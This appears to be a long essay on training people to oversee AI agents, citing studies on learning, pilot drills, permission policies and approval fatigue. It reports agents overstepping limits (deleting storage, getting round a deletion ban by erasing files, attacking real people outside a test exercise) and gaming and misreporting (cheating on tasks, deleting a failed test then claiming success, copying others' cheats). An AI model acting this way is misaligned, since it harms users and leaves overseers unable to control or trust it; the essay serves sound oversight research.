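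Learners may be poor judges of which exercises help them most. In pilot sessions, Narayan noticed that people often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. Overseers may similarly prefer sessions in which the agent acts as they expected, even if surprising sessions would teach them more.

Studying wrong predictions may be more useful for overseers who already know something about the agent. Narayan notes that in mathematics classes, students with more prior knowledge tend to benefit more from erroneous examples. *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples prior to instruction* (2021) found that among students who observed a productive-failure exercise, those who already knew more gained more from the instruction that followed, while prior knowledge made no difference for students who attempted the problem themselves. Beginners may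 therefore learn more from making their own predictions than from studying a colleague's.

### One set of agent sessions, used differently

The invented sessions about the failed login show how the choice of activity could matter. In three of the five, the agent deleted a test system's storage volume without asking. It asked first when the data was live, and when deleting volumes was banned, it got around the ban by erasing the files.

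A trainer could begin with the rule "this agent asks before touching live data" and have overseers check it against each session. They would probably learn the rule, but they might miss the pattern across sessions, as the students who received the density formula before seeing the clown buses tended to do. The trainer could instead hold back the session with the ban, ask overseers to write one rule that fits the other four, and have them use it to predict what the agent does in the fifth.

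An overseer might write, "It does whatever finishes the job unless live data is involved." That rule fits all four sessions but doesn't cover what the agent does when an action is banned. One overseer might predict that the agent will obey and stop, and another that it will delete the volume anyway. Both would be wrong, which would give each a specific reason to listen when the trainer explains that the agent followed the wording of the ban but not its purpose. The trainer can then go through the overseers' rules and show which sessions each rule predicts correctly.

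This plan extrapolates from lessons about statistics, memory and density, where the teacher knows the right answer. Someone training overseers may have only a rule that has worked so far, and should say so. Overseers can then keep testing the rule at work by writing down what they expect before an agent acts and comparing that with what happens. Writing the prediction down matters because people who know the outcome easily convince themselves they saw it coming. Armies do something similar in after-action reviews, where soldiers discuss what they meant to happen, what did happen and why.

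## Where procedural onboarding runs out

Giving overseers a checklist takes less time than asking them to find a rule, test it and revise it. Procedural onboarding is also easy to audit, because a manager can check the records to see whether an overseer followed the steps. An instruction such as "if the agent asks for customers' data, refuse and call the duty manager" works even if the overseer has no idea why the agent wants the data. People often use complicated machines without understanding them. *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983) points out that almost everyone can make a telephone call, although few people know how the telephone system works.

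### Learning a control panel by rote

Kieras and Bovair tested when it helps to know how a machine works. They taught 40 people to make one light flash by operating a panel of switches, buttons and lights. Participants learned ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. Half learned the steps by rote. The other half first learned a device model, which consisted of a description and diagram of what was supposedly inside the panel.

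In the device model, which came from *Star Trek*, the panel fired a starship's phasers. Power flowed through a booster into a main and a secondary accumulator, and a selector switch connected one of them to the phasers. Indicator lights showed whether the booster and the main accumulator were working. Both groups then had the same training in the ten procedures.

| Result | Learned by rote | Learned the device model first |
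|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 270 seconds | 194 seconds |
| Correct across all three tests | 67% | 80% |
| Correct after one week | 71% | 78% |
| Took a shortcut after one week, where one existed | 16% | 48% |

Rote learning was good enough for routine work. After a week, the people who had learned by rote still carried out the two normal procedures correctly 95% and 87% of the time. They also spent less time in training overall, because the device model took 19 minutes to learn and saved less than 13 minutes of practice on the procedures.

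The device model was more useful when the machine malfunctioned. Kieras and Bovair had deliberately made some of the malfunction procedures wasteful. Learners had to go through the whole firing sequence even if the booster light was off, a sign that the phasers could not fire. Someone who knew the diagram could see this and shut the panel down at once.

In one malfunction, the main accumulator's light was on but the phasers did not fire, so the fault had to be in the phasers and switching to the secondary accumulator was pointless. Yet 90% of the rote learners tried it, as did 80% of those with the device model, whose diagram contained the information they needed. Kieras and Bovair suggest that people had merged several procedures into a single habit of always trying the other accumulator before giving up.

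Learning the device model also caused some errors. People who had learned it were more likely to skip the firing button because they wrongly concluded that the device could not work. This mistake accounted for 28% of their errors, compared with 5% of the rote learners'. An overseer who reasons from a mental model may similarly rule out an action that the agent then takes.

### Which knowledge of a device helps

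In a second experiment, Kieras and Bovair had participants work out the procedures themselves while thinking aloud. Those who knew the device model reasoned directly from it and found the right steps in almost the shortest possible time. The others found similarly correct procedures by trial and error, with much more effort.

Kieras and Bovair conclude that even a superficial device model helps if people can use it to infer what to do. In a later report, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras adds that a system's overall purpose and the principles behind it are not important for inferring what to do. Knowing how the components connected to each other and to the controls was the useful part.

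If the same holds for overseers, a lecture on how neural networks learn will help them little, and a diagram of what the agent can access should help more. At PocketOS, an overseer could have inferred from such a diagram that an agent with the stray token could destroy everything with a single command, even without knowing of any earlier incident.

The diagram would not have shown whether the agent would pick up the token. To predict that, an overseer needs to know about the agent's policy, which nobody can draw as a few boxes and arrows. The phaser panel also behaved the same way every time, and mistakes had no consequences. Overseers can learn by trial and error only if they have a sandbox where the agent can do no harm.

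### Emergencies in an unfamiliar form

Airline pilots practise emergency procedures far more than most overseers of AI agents are ever likely to. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes a study by NASA research psychologist Steve Casner and airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams of how well this practice prepares pilots. In a realistic simulator, 18 active Boeing 747 pilots all responded correctly to emergencies that matched the ones in their training. When the same emergencies arose in ways they had not met before, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors.

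The pilots handled the familiar version of the emergency, so they knew what to do. According to Geven, typical drills don't include practice in recognising the many forms an emergency can take. Similarly, most students in the tumour experiments remembered the story but didn't think of it while working on the problem.

Suppose a course teaches overseers to stop an agent that is about to delete a live database, and every exercise uses a command containing the word "delete". On the job, the agent might run a script called "tidy" that deletes the database, or overwrite the database with an empty copy. An overseer who knows the procedure perfectly could still fail to stop either action.

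Casner recommends varying the drills and sometimes surprising people. Researchers in the Netherlands tested a version of this advice with 20 airline pilots, who flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers. Each pilot practised 14 short runs in which an engine or the rudder failed.

Ten of the pilots knew before each run what would fail and repeated each type of run several times in a row. The other ten knew at first only that something would fail. The researchers mixed the types of failure for this group and varied details such as the timing and the wind. After these pilots had met a problem once, the researchers explained it, so both groups learned how to respond.

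The test combined failures that the pilots had practised separately. One engine gradually lost power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots then had to land, which they had not practised. When one engine pulls harder than the other, the aircraft rolls and turns to one side. At low speed the controls cannot correct this, so a pilot has to land faster than usual or use very little power.

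Nine of the ten pilots who had varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten who had predictable practice. Three pilots in the second group added power when they lost control, which made the problem worse.

During practice, however, the pilots given varied drills generally took longer to identify the failures. A trainer who judged the two courses by how smoothly practice went would probably have chosen the wrong one.

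The varied practice did not make pilots better at handling surprises in general. In another test, where the airspeed indicator gradually began to show false readings, the two groups did not differ significantly. The pilots seem to have learned how an aircraft behaves when its engines pull unevenly, which helped only when it was relevant. Similarly, an overseer who has practised with many kinds of login failure may be no better prepared for an agent that misreports its results.

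The study was small. It tested the pilots soon after about half an hour of flying, so the advantage might not last for months. Something failed in every practice run, so the pilots never had to decide whether anything was wrong, which is a large part of an overseer's job. Varied drills for overseers should include uneventful sessions.

### Rules written before the agent starts

Organisations can also write procedures for the agent that set out in advance what it may do. If these rules work, overseers have less to predict. For example, an overseer who has blocked all deletions does not have to predict when the agent will delete something. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in the software industry.

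Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The researcher had scripted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan calls these actions overreach.

One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the actions a language model flagged. A third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

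| Result | Approved each action | Model flagged actions | Wrote rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests for overreach that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

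The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model review, but this difference was no longer significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

The "never" rules stopped all 31 overreach actions that they covered. But people chose "never" for only 16 of their 140 rules and "ask" for 114, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day. They approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. A person had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group.

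The private information category shows why writing a rule requires foresight. None of the necessary actions involved private information, so a "never" rule would have blocked overreach without blocking anything necessary. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". They had judged just two examples from each category before writing the rules and could not have known what the agent would try to do, so "ask" was a reasonable choice.

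Training might therefore improve the rules people write. A trainer could first show them an ordinary day of the agent's actions, including some overreach, and have them predict which actions each rule would stop. Yan similarly suggests that the software could preview typical actions that an "ask" rule would send back as requests. Yan's study tested neither idea.

It is unclear why the people who wrote rules approved so much. The groups saw slightly different requests, because "allow" and "never" rules removed some of them. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because 60% of all overreach actions, including those the rules settled, went ahead among the rule writers, compared with 40% among people who reviewed each action.

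Tiredness is not a good explanation either. Participants finished the study in about 11 minutes on average, and the group with the most requests approved the smallest share of the overreach. Perhaps people who had written a rule felt they had already been careful. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan recruited extra people only for the group that wrote rules.

Some of the approvals were probably sensible. Among people who approved each action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many users would welcome even if they had not asked for it. The money and messages were also imaginary, so approving a request had no real consequences.

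Even so, better detection alone would not have solved the problem. The language model flagged all seven overreach actions, but people still approved nearly half of those requests. People in all three groups reported high control, so they did not notice the difference in protection.

Rules also depend on a person or program recognising which actions they cover. In a separate test, Yan used a language model to sort 120 agent tools into categories. When Yan simulated "never" rules, they failed to stop 14% of the tools in a forbidden category. This is similar to the pilots' difficulty, because knowing the right response doesn't help when the situation doesn't appear to call for it.

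In the simulated day, five actions fell outside all four categories, and the agent carried them out automatically. This did no harm, because the day's tasks required all five. But an agent that carries out any action its rules don't cover is dangerous in untrained cases, because often nobody thought to write a rule for them.

### Approval fatigue and loss of skill

Over months of real work, fatigue may matter much more than it did in Yan's short session. Researchers and AI companies call it approval fatigue when people stop caring about repeated requests, as some developers did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both named it a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation. In the same consultation, Microsoft argued for sending only uncertain or higher-impact actions to human reviewers.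 Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause approval fatigue on purpose, or to show reviewers summaries that make an action look harmless.

Approval fatigue can also corrupt the records that software learns from. A tool might take 50 quick approvals as a sign that the user no longer wants it to ask. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only show that the user was tired.

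*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at overseeing them. It draws on what Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine does more of the work, its operators get less practice, so they are least prepared when they are needed. An overseer who approves database changes but never makes one may gradually lose the ability to tell a safe change from a dangerous one.

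Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat users' approvals as evidence of good work and train agents on them, tired overseers may reward whatever is easiest to approve. The agents could then learn to write confident, simplified summaries that make careful review even less likely.

The feedback loop is a plausible hypothesis, but much of the evidence for it is indirect. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which does not show that someone supervising an agent will miss its mistakes. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long workplace study of cancer specialists' use of AI and describes early gains in efficiency that hid an erosion of expertise. However, these specialists were using AI for their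 own work, not supervising an agent. Passi also co-wrote the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so the two papers are not fully independent.

An overseer can lose skill in the underlying work without losing knowledge of the agent. A database administrator who has not written a command for a year may still know that the agent looks for another access key when something blocks it, but may no longer see at a glance what the agent's next command would destroy.

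Mitchell and colleagues propose three kinds of training:

- Overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- They learn what kinds of errors to expect and how to check a fluent claim against other evidence.
- They learn to notice when their own attention is slipping.

Teaching people what errors to expect is close to teaching them failure patterns, so it has the best support from experiments on predicting AI. Regular practice at the underlying work should at least keep people's skills at that work fresh. Monitoring one's own attention is a more general ability, and research on cognitive training gives reasons to doubt that practising such abilities helps much in other situations. An organisation should test attention-monitoring courses before relying on them.

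Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether overseers catch them. An overseer who misses some could take a break, move to other work or retrain. The Boeing 747 results suggest that if every planted error looks like the ones in the course, overseers may catch them all and still miss a real error that looks different.

They also propose having people record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. If people instead recorded what they expected the agent to do, this would become a prediction task. An organisation could run the task a few times a week with recordings of real sessions to see whether overseers' predictions were getting worse.

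Such checks are a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could misuse the results in performance reviews. People may also work to improve their score in ways that make their oversight worse.

### What EU law requires

Three articles of the European Union's AI Act cover what people who operate or oversee AI systems should know and be able to do. They place duties on providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and on deployers, which use them in their work.

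| Article | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers support the development of their staff's AI literacy | Now |
| 14 | Providers design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

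Article 4 of the AI Act previously required organisations to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" as best they could, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) relaxed this duty with effect from 27 July 2026. Organisations must now take measures to support AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. According to the regulation's preamble, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller companies.

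Article 26 is more demanding. Its current text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", but the sentence does not define what is necessary.

Article 14 of the Act gives more detail on the abilities overseers need. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise them, overseers should be able to monitor a system for anomalies, interpret its output, and override or reverse what it does. They should also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong.

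The 2026 regulation left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged, but it lets the European Commission limit Article 14 for some products if other EU safety law already gives equal protection. It also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as machinery.

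Even then, many agents will fall outside these rules, because whether a system is high-risk depends on its use. A coding agent that maintains a car rental company's database would probably not count as high-risk, although the PocketOS case shows how much damage such an agent can do.

The Act does not require anyone to test whether overseers can predict what a system will do. Of the three articles, Article 14 comes closest, because it calls for overseers to understand a system's capacities and limitations. Someone who understands these well should be able to say where the system is likely to fail.

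An organisation could therefore try to meet its duties with a slide presentation, a checklist and an attendance list. That might well be enough for Article 4. Under Article 26, a regulator could still ask how the organisation knows its overseers are competent, and their scores on a well-designed prediction task would be much better evidence than the attendance list.

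## What language-model agents add to the problem

A prediction task can measure an overseer's skill only if the agent behaves regularly enough to be predicted. The simulated delivery robot had three fixed weights, and the phaser panel responded to each switch the same way every time. A language-model agent, however, may handle the same task differently on two occasions, and its developers may replace the model within months. A trainer therefore has to work out which facts about the agent will stay true long enough to be worth teaching.

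### What is regular enough to teach

Today's agents are most consistent in how they go wrong. They often go beyond what the user allowed in order to finish a task or make it look finished. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks, and all but one cheated when nothing in the prompt discouraged it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes similar tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, in which all five models took banned shortcuts. AISI used a language model to look for the cheating and warns that it may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher.

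Users describe the same tendency. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. The model labelled 43.4% as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 43.1% as "other misalignment". The size of that last category suggests that a short list of failure types would leave a lot out. Nobody has verified the reports, and like any set of incident reports, they don't show how often agents misbehave.

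An agent's access is also regular, and much easier to check. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027) gives the example of a user who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files named in .gitignore, which lists files for git to leave out of a project's history. If the belief is wrong, the user may send sensitive data to another company without realising it. A trainer can test such a belief in a few minutes, and the answer will usually stay true until someone changes the software or its settings.

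So it is reasonable to teach even people who will supervise several models that an agent tends to look for a way around whatever blocks it. How often agents do this, in which situations, and what exactly they do vary much more from model to model.

### The same task, different behaviour

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and an agent's early choices affect what it finds and does later. Two runs of the same task can therefore end very differently. In July 2026, AISI repeatedly gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise, with internet access and without the model's usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

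An overseer who sees only the task description would do best to predict that the model will stay within the exercise in any given run. That prediction is right 79% of the time, but it misses all nine runs in which the model leaves the exercise, which are the ones that matter. More training would not help, because the task description is the same in every run. If an agent does something in a share q of runs that look identical to the overseer, nobody can predict it correctly more often than q or 1 − q, whichever is larger.

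An overseer can still learn the rate. On the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who always gives these actions a probability of 0% averages 0.21, and someone who always says 21% averages 0.17. The improvement is small, but the overseer who says 21% also knows that the exercise needs watching. The rate is only a rough estimate, since nine cases in 43 runs would fit a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 35% reasonably well.

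The uncertainty probably shrinks as a run goes on. Once an agent starts looking outside the systems it was given, the chance that it will act there is presumably much higher than 21%. A trainer could stop a recording at several points and ask overseers for a new prediction each time, to see whether they notice when the odds change.

### Behaviour too rare to learn from experience

Many of the actions that worry organisations are much rarer than one run in five. Suppose an agent does something in a share p of its runs. The chance that one run does not include it is 1 − p, and if the runs are independent, the chance that n runs in a row do not include it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore:

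1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent shows a behaviour in a fraction p of its runs, an overseer needs to review n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. When p is 1%, that means 299 runs, which would take six working weeks at ten a day. The overseer would have a 37% chance of not seeing the behaviour in the first hundred runs. Comparing two cases of the behaviour requires seeing it at least twice, which takes 473 runs for the same 95% chance.

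Rates in real use can be lower still. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used a language model to look for coding sessions in which the agent oversold its work, making it sound more complete or better checked than it was. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of sessions from a public collection but only 0.1% of sessions at Transluce, the research organisation where Zhang works.

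| Behaviour | Share of runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 acts outside the exercise | 20.9% | 13 |
| Severe overselling, public sessions | 1.8% | 165 |
| An invented behaviour | 1% | 299 |
| Severe overselling, Transluce's sessions | 0.1% | 2,995 |

The two groups of sessions involved different people, projects and mixes of models, so it is hard to say why the rates differ. But the gap is a good reason not to assume a published rate will hold in another organisation.

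The formula also assumes that overseers recognise the behaviour when it happens. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs and they notice it only half the time, which is plausible when the agent's summary hides it, they need 598 runs instead of 299.

The trainer can avoid most of this waiting by staging the right situation. Suppose the agent lacks a login in 2% of sessions and takes someone else's key in half of those, so it misbehaves in 1% of sessions overall. It never misbehaves this way in the 98% of sessions where it has a login. In a sandbox where the login is always missing, the overseer has a 97% chance of seeing the misbehaviour within five runs.

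Trainers need to know what triggers a behaviour before they can stage it, so collected cases are useful. Besides user reports, they can draw on *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which gathers cases from three sources, including evaluators' own tests. In 25 of its cases the agent both overstepped and deceived someone, and in 5 it took steps that might have fooled a user who looked more closely. The agent never effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs in any of the cases. If that holds more widely, an organisation should be able to find many of the cases it needs by searching its own logs.

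### What changes the agent's behaviour, and what doesn't

An overseer's guess about which features of a situation matter to an agent can be badly wrong. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Most copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected, although a human colleague would probably take that label as a warning.

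The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. An overseer who looked only at the current task could not have told the two groups apart, so prediction exercises should show learners what the agent has already read as well as the screen at the moment of decision.

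An agent's stated view of an action can be just as misleading. Most people expect a colleague who says an action would harm others not to take it, and untrained overseers would probably expect the same of an agent. After the July incident, AISI (2026) investigated why Mythos 5 had acted against real people who had nothing to do with the exercise.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated replays of the exercise, the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results. In AISI's earlier cheating tests, models asked afterwards whether they had cheated called their conduct wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute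 tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out.

Asking an agent what it would do is therefore a poor substitute for watching it. Its remarks during a run may still be a useful cue. If an agent mentions a rule, that at least shows the rule bears on what it is considering, and the overseer can look more closely at the next few steps. But overseers who learn to assume that an agent won't do what it knows is wrong will miss the cases where it does.

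An agent may also behave differently in a training sandbox than at work if it believes that nothing in the sandbox is real. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. In a training sandbox, that conclusion would be correct. Trainers can't be sure that an agent's behavior there matches its behavior at work, so the course should include some recordings from real sessions.

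### Differences between models

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing test results that show how much an agent's behavior depends on its model. One test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. The agent deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it.

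The table combines figures from Gray Swan and Faisal. The last column applies the formula for rare behaviour to scenarios picked at random.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 373 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 72 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | 36 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% | 20 |
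| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% | 15 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | 4 |

Someone could work with GPT-6.2 Astra on tasks like these for weeks without seeing it cheat, and would then be badly prepared if the organisation switched to a cheaper model. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, they would almost certainly see cheating within a morning. The exact order of the models in the table is uncertain. For example, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may cheat about as often as Gemini 4 Neon. But the difference between the top and bottom rows is larger than any plausible error.

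Overseers can't just learn which models are careful, because the ranking depends on the behaviour. Faisal notes that Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. An overseer moving from an OpenAI agent to a Gemini agent might need to worry more about shortcuts and less about planted instructions.

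Models also respond differently to the same written rule. When Kouremetis added instructions against cheating, the strictest version cut the overall rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the instructions increased it in four models. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers toward probing the test system. An overseer who had learned to watch for web searches would have seen fewer and might have concluded that the rule was working better than it was.

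### When the model is replaced

An overseer's mental model of an AI system can be accurate at first and wrong a few months later. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that an update which makes an AI system more accurate can make the person and the AI together less accurate. People learn where the old system fails and check its work there, so they may miss errors if the new system fails somewhere else.

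Suppose an AI system gets 80 of 100 cases right, and an overseer has learned to check only the other 20 and corrects every error. An update raises the system's score to 85, but it now gets 15 of the 20 checked cases right and 70 of the 80 unchecked ones. The system makes five fewer errors than before, but ten errors now get past the overseer instead of none.

Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if it introduces few new errors of this kind. They measure compatibility as the share of cases the old system got right that the new one also gets right, which here is 70/80, or 87.5%. An organisation could adapt this measure for an agent by running the old and new models on the same situations and counting how often they take the same action.

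Developers now replace models very frequently. Gray Swan's tracker has reports dated between 10 and 18 November 2026 on five new models from two developers. A newer model may behave better or worse than earlier ones. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less often than Claude Opus 5 in Gray Swan's test, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models. An overseer trained on Claude Opus 5 would probably raise too many false alarms about Claude Opus 5.5, while one trained on the earlier OpenAI models would probably miss more of GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned actions.

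Developers often present an update as fixing a known problem, but the fix, like an overseer's training, may not transfer to new cases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested whether several ways of training older Claude models improved their behaviour beyond the training cases. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training it directly on cases like those in the test also improved its score, but not its results in separate audits. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

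If a developer announces that a new model no longer deletes databases without asking, an overseer should not expect it to be equally careful with payments or email, because the fix may cover only cases like the ones that prompted it. A trainer can check how far the fix extends by testing the new model on cases that resemble the original incident and others that don't.

Overseers can refresh their expectations before switching to a new agent by replaying recorded work with it. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) built a program that takes a developer's recorded session with one coding agent and reruns it with another. The developer's original messages may no longer make sense when the new agent does something different, so the program infers what the developer wanted and writes new replies.

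Sixteen people who use coding agents each supplied a session of their own. They predicted how three agents would rank on it, read the replays with the agents' names hidden, and ranked them again. Fourteen people changed their ranking, and ten changed their first choice. Fifteen agreed that they had learned something new about the agents, and twelve concluded that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough for their session.

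Those changes are about what guesswork would produce. Three agents can be ranked in six orders, so if the two rankings were unrelated, about 13 of the 16 people (five in six) would change their ranking, and about 11 (two in three) would change their first choice. Experienced users may therefore have had almost no idea which agent would suit their work. The agents may also have performed so similarly in the short replays, which lasted at most three turns each, that the second ranking was partly arbitrary.

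The study measured what people felt they had learned but did not test whether they could predict an agent's actions in a new session. Kim and colleagues also found that the best model depended on the user. In a comparison of five models on 58 recorded tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol ranked first when none of the user's requests depended on what happened during the session, and fourth when some of them did. Even with the same model, what an overseer learns from a colleague's sessions may not apply to the overseer's own.

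### The missing experiment

The most direct test of overseer training would be to teach people about a language-model agent with contrasting cases, then ask them to predict what it does in new cases near a boundary. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Kim and colleagues worked with real agents but did not test predictions of their actions. Stringham and colleagues asked for something close to a prediction, but it was about a model's answers, and they had no control group. Lee and colleagues tested predictions on new maps, but only for simulated robots whose rewards the researchers knew exactly.

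Two groups of people and one agent would be enough for a first study.

1. **Fix the agent.** The researchers choose an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so that no company can change it halfway through. The four open-weight models in Gray Swan's test cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, so a model of this kind should produce plenty of boundary cases.
2. **Build the cases.** They vary one feature at a time, such as whether the data is live or who issued the key, and run each version 100 times. With only 20 runs, the measured rate would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points for an action the agent takes half the time. With 100 runs it is 5 points.
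3. **Teach both groups.** Everyone sees the same recordings for the same length of time and hears the same explanation afterwards. One group compares pairs that differ in one feature. The other reads the recordings one by one, in an order that separates the pairs, and summarises each.
4. **Test them two weeks later.** Everyone gives the probability that the agent will go ahead without asking in 20 new cases, which involve at least five kinds of obstacle that the course left out. In half of them the agent usually goes ahead, and in the other half it usually asks or stops.

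Scoring predictions against a single run would penalize people for the agent's randomness, so the researchers should compare each stated probability with how often the agent goes ahead in 100 runs. If it goes ahead in 80, someone who said 70% has a squared error of 0.01, and someone who said 20% has one of 0.36. The researchers should also count hits and false alarms, treating any answer above 50% as a prediction that the agent will go ahead.

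Suppose people who read the recordings one by one predict the agent's usual action in 60% of cases, and people who compare pairs predict it in 70%. If people's underlying ability has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, 35 people in each group would give the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Nearly a quarter of Narayan's participants dropped out within two days, so the researchers should recruit at least 90 people in total for a test after two weeks.

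This design isolates the effect of comparing cases, but it cannot show whether either course is better than none. Testing that would require a third group of about 35 people who spend the same time on ordinary procedural onboarding. A double-transfer test, with a few logs from a second model, would show whether either course makes it easier to learn about a replacement model. If the first two groups did equally well on both tests, trainers might be able to skip the considerable work of building matched pairs and show overseers a good range of recordings instead.
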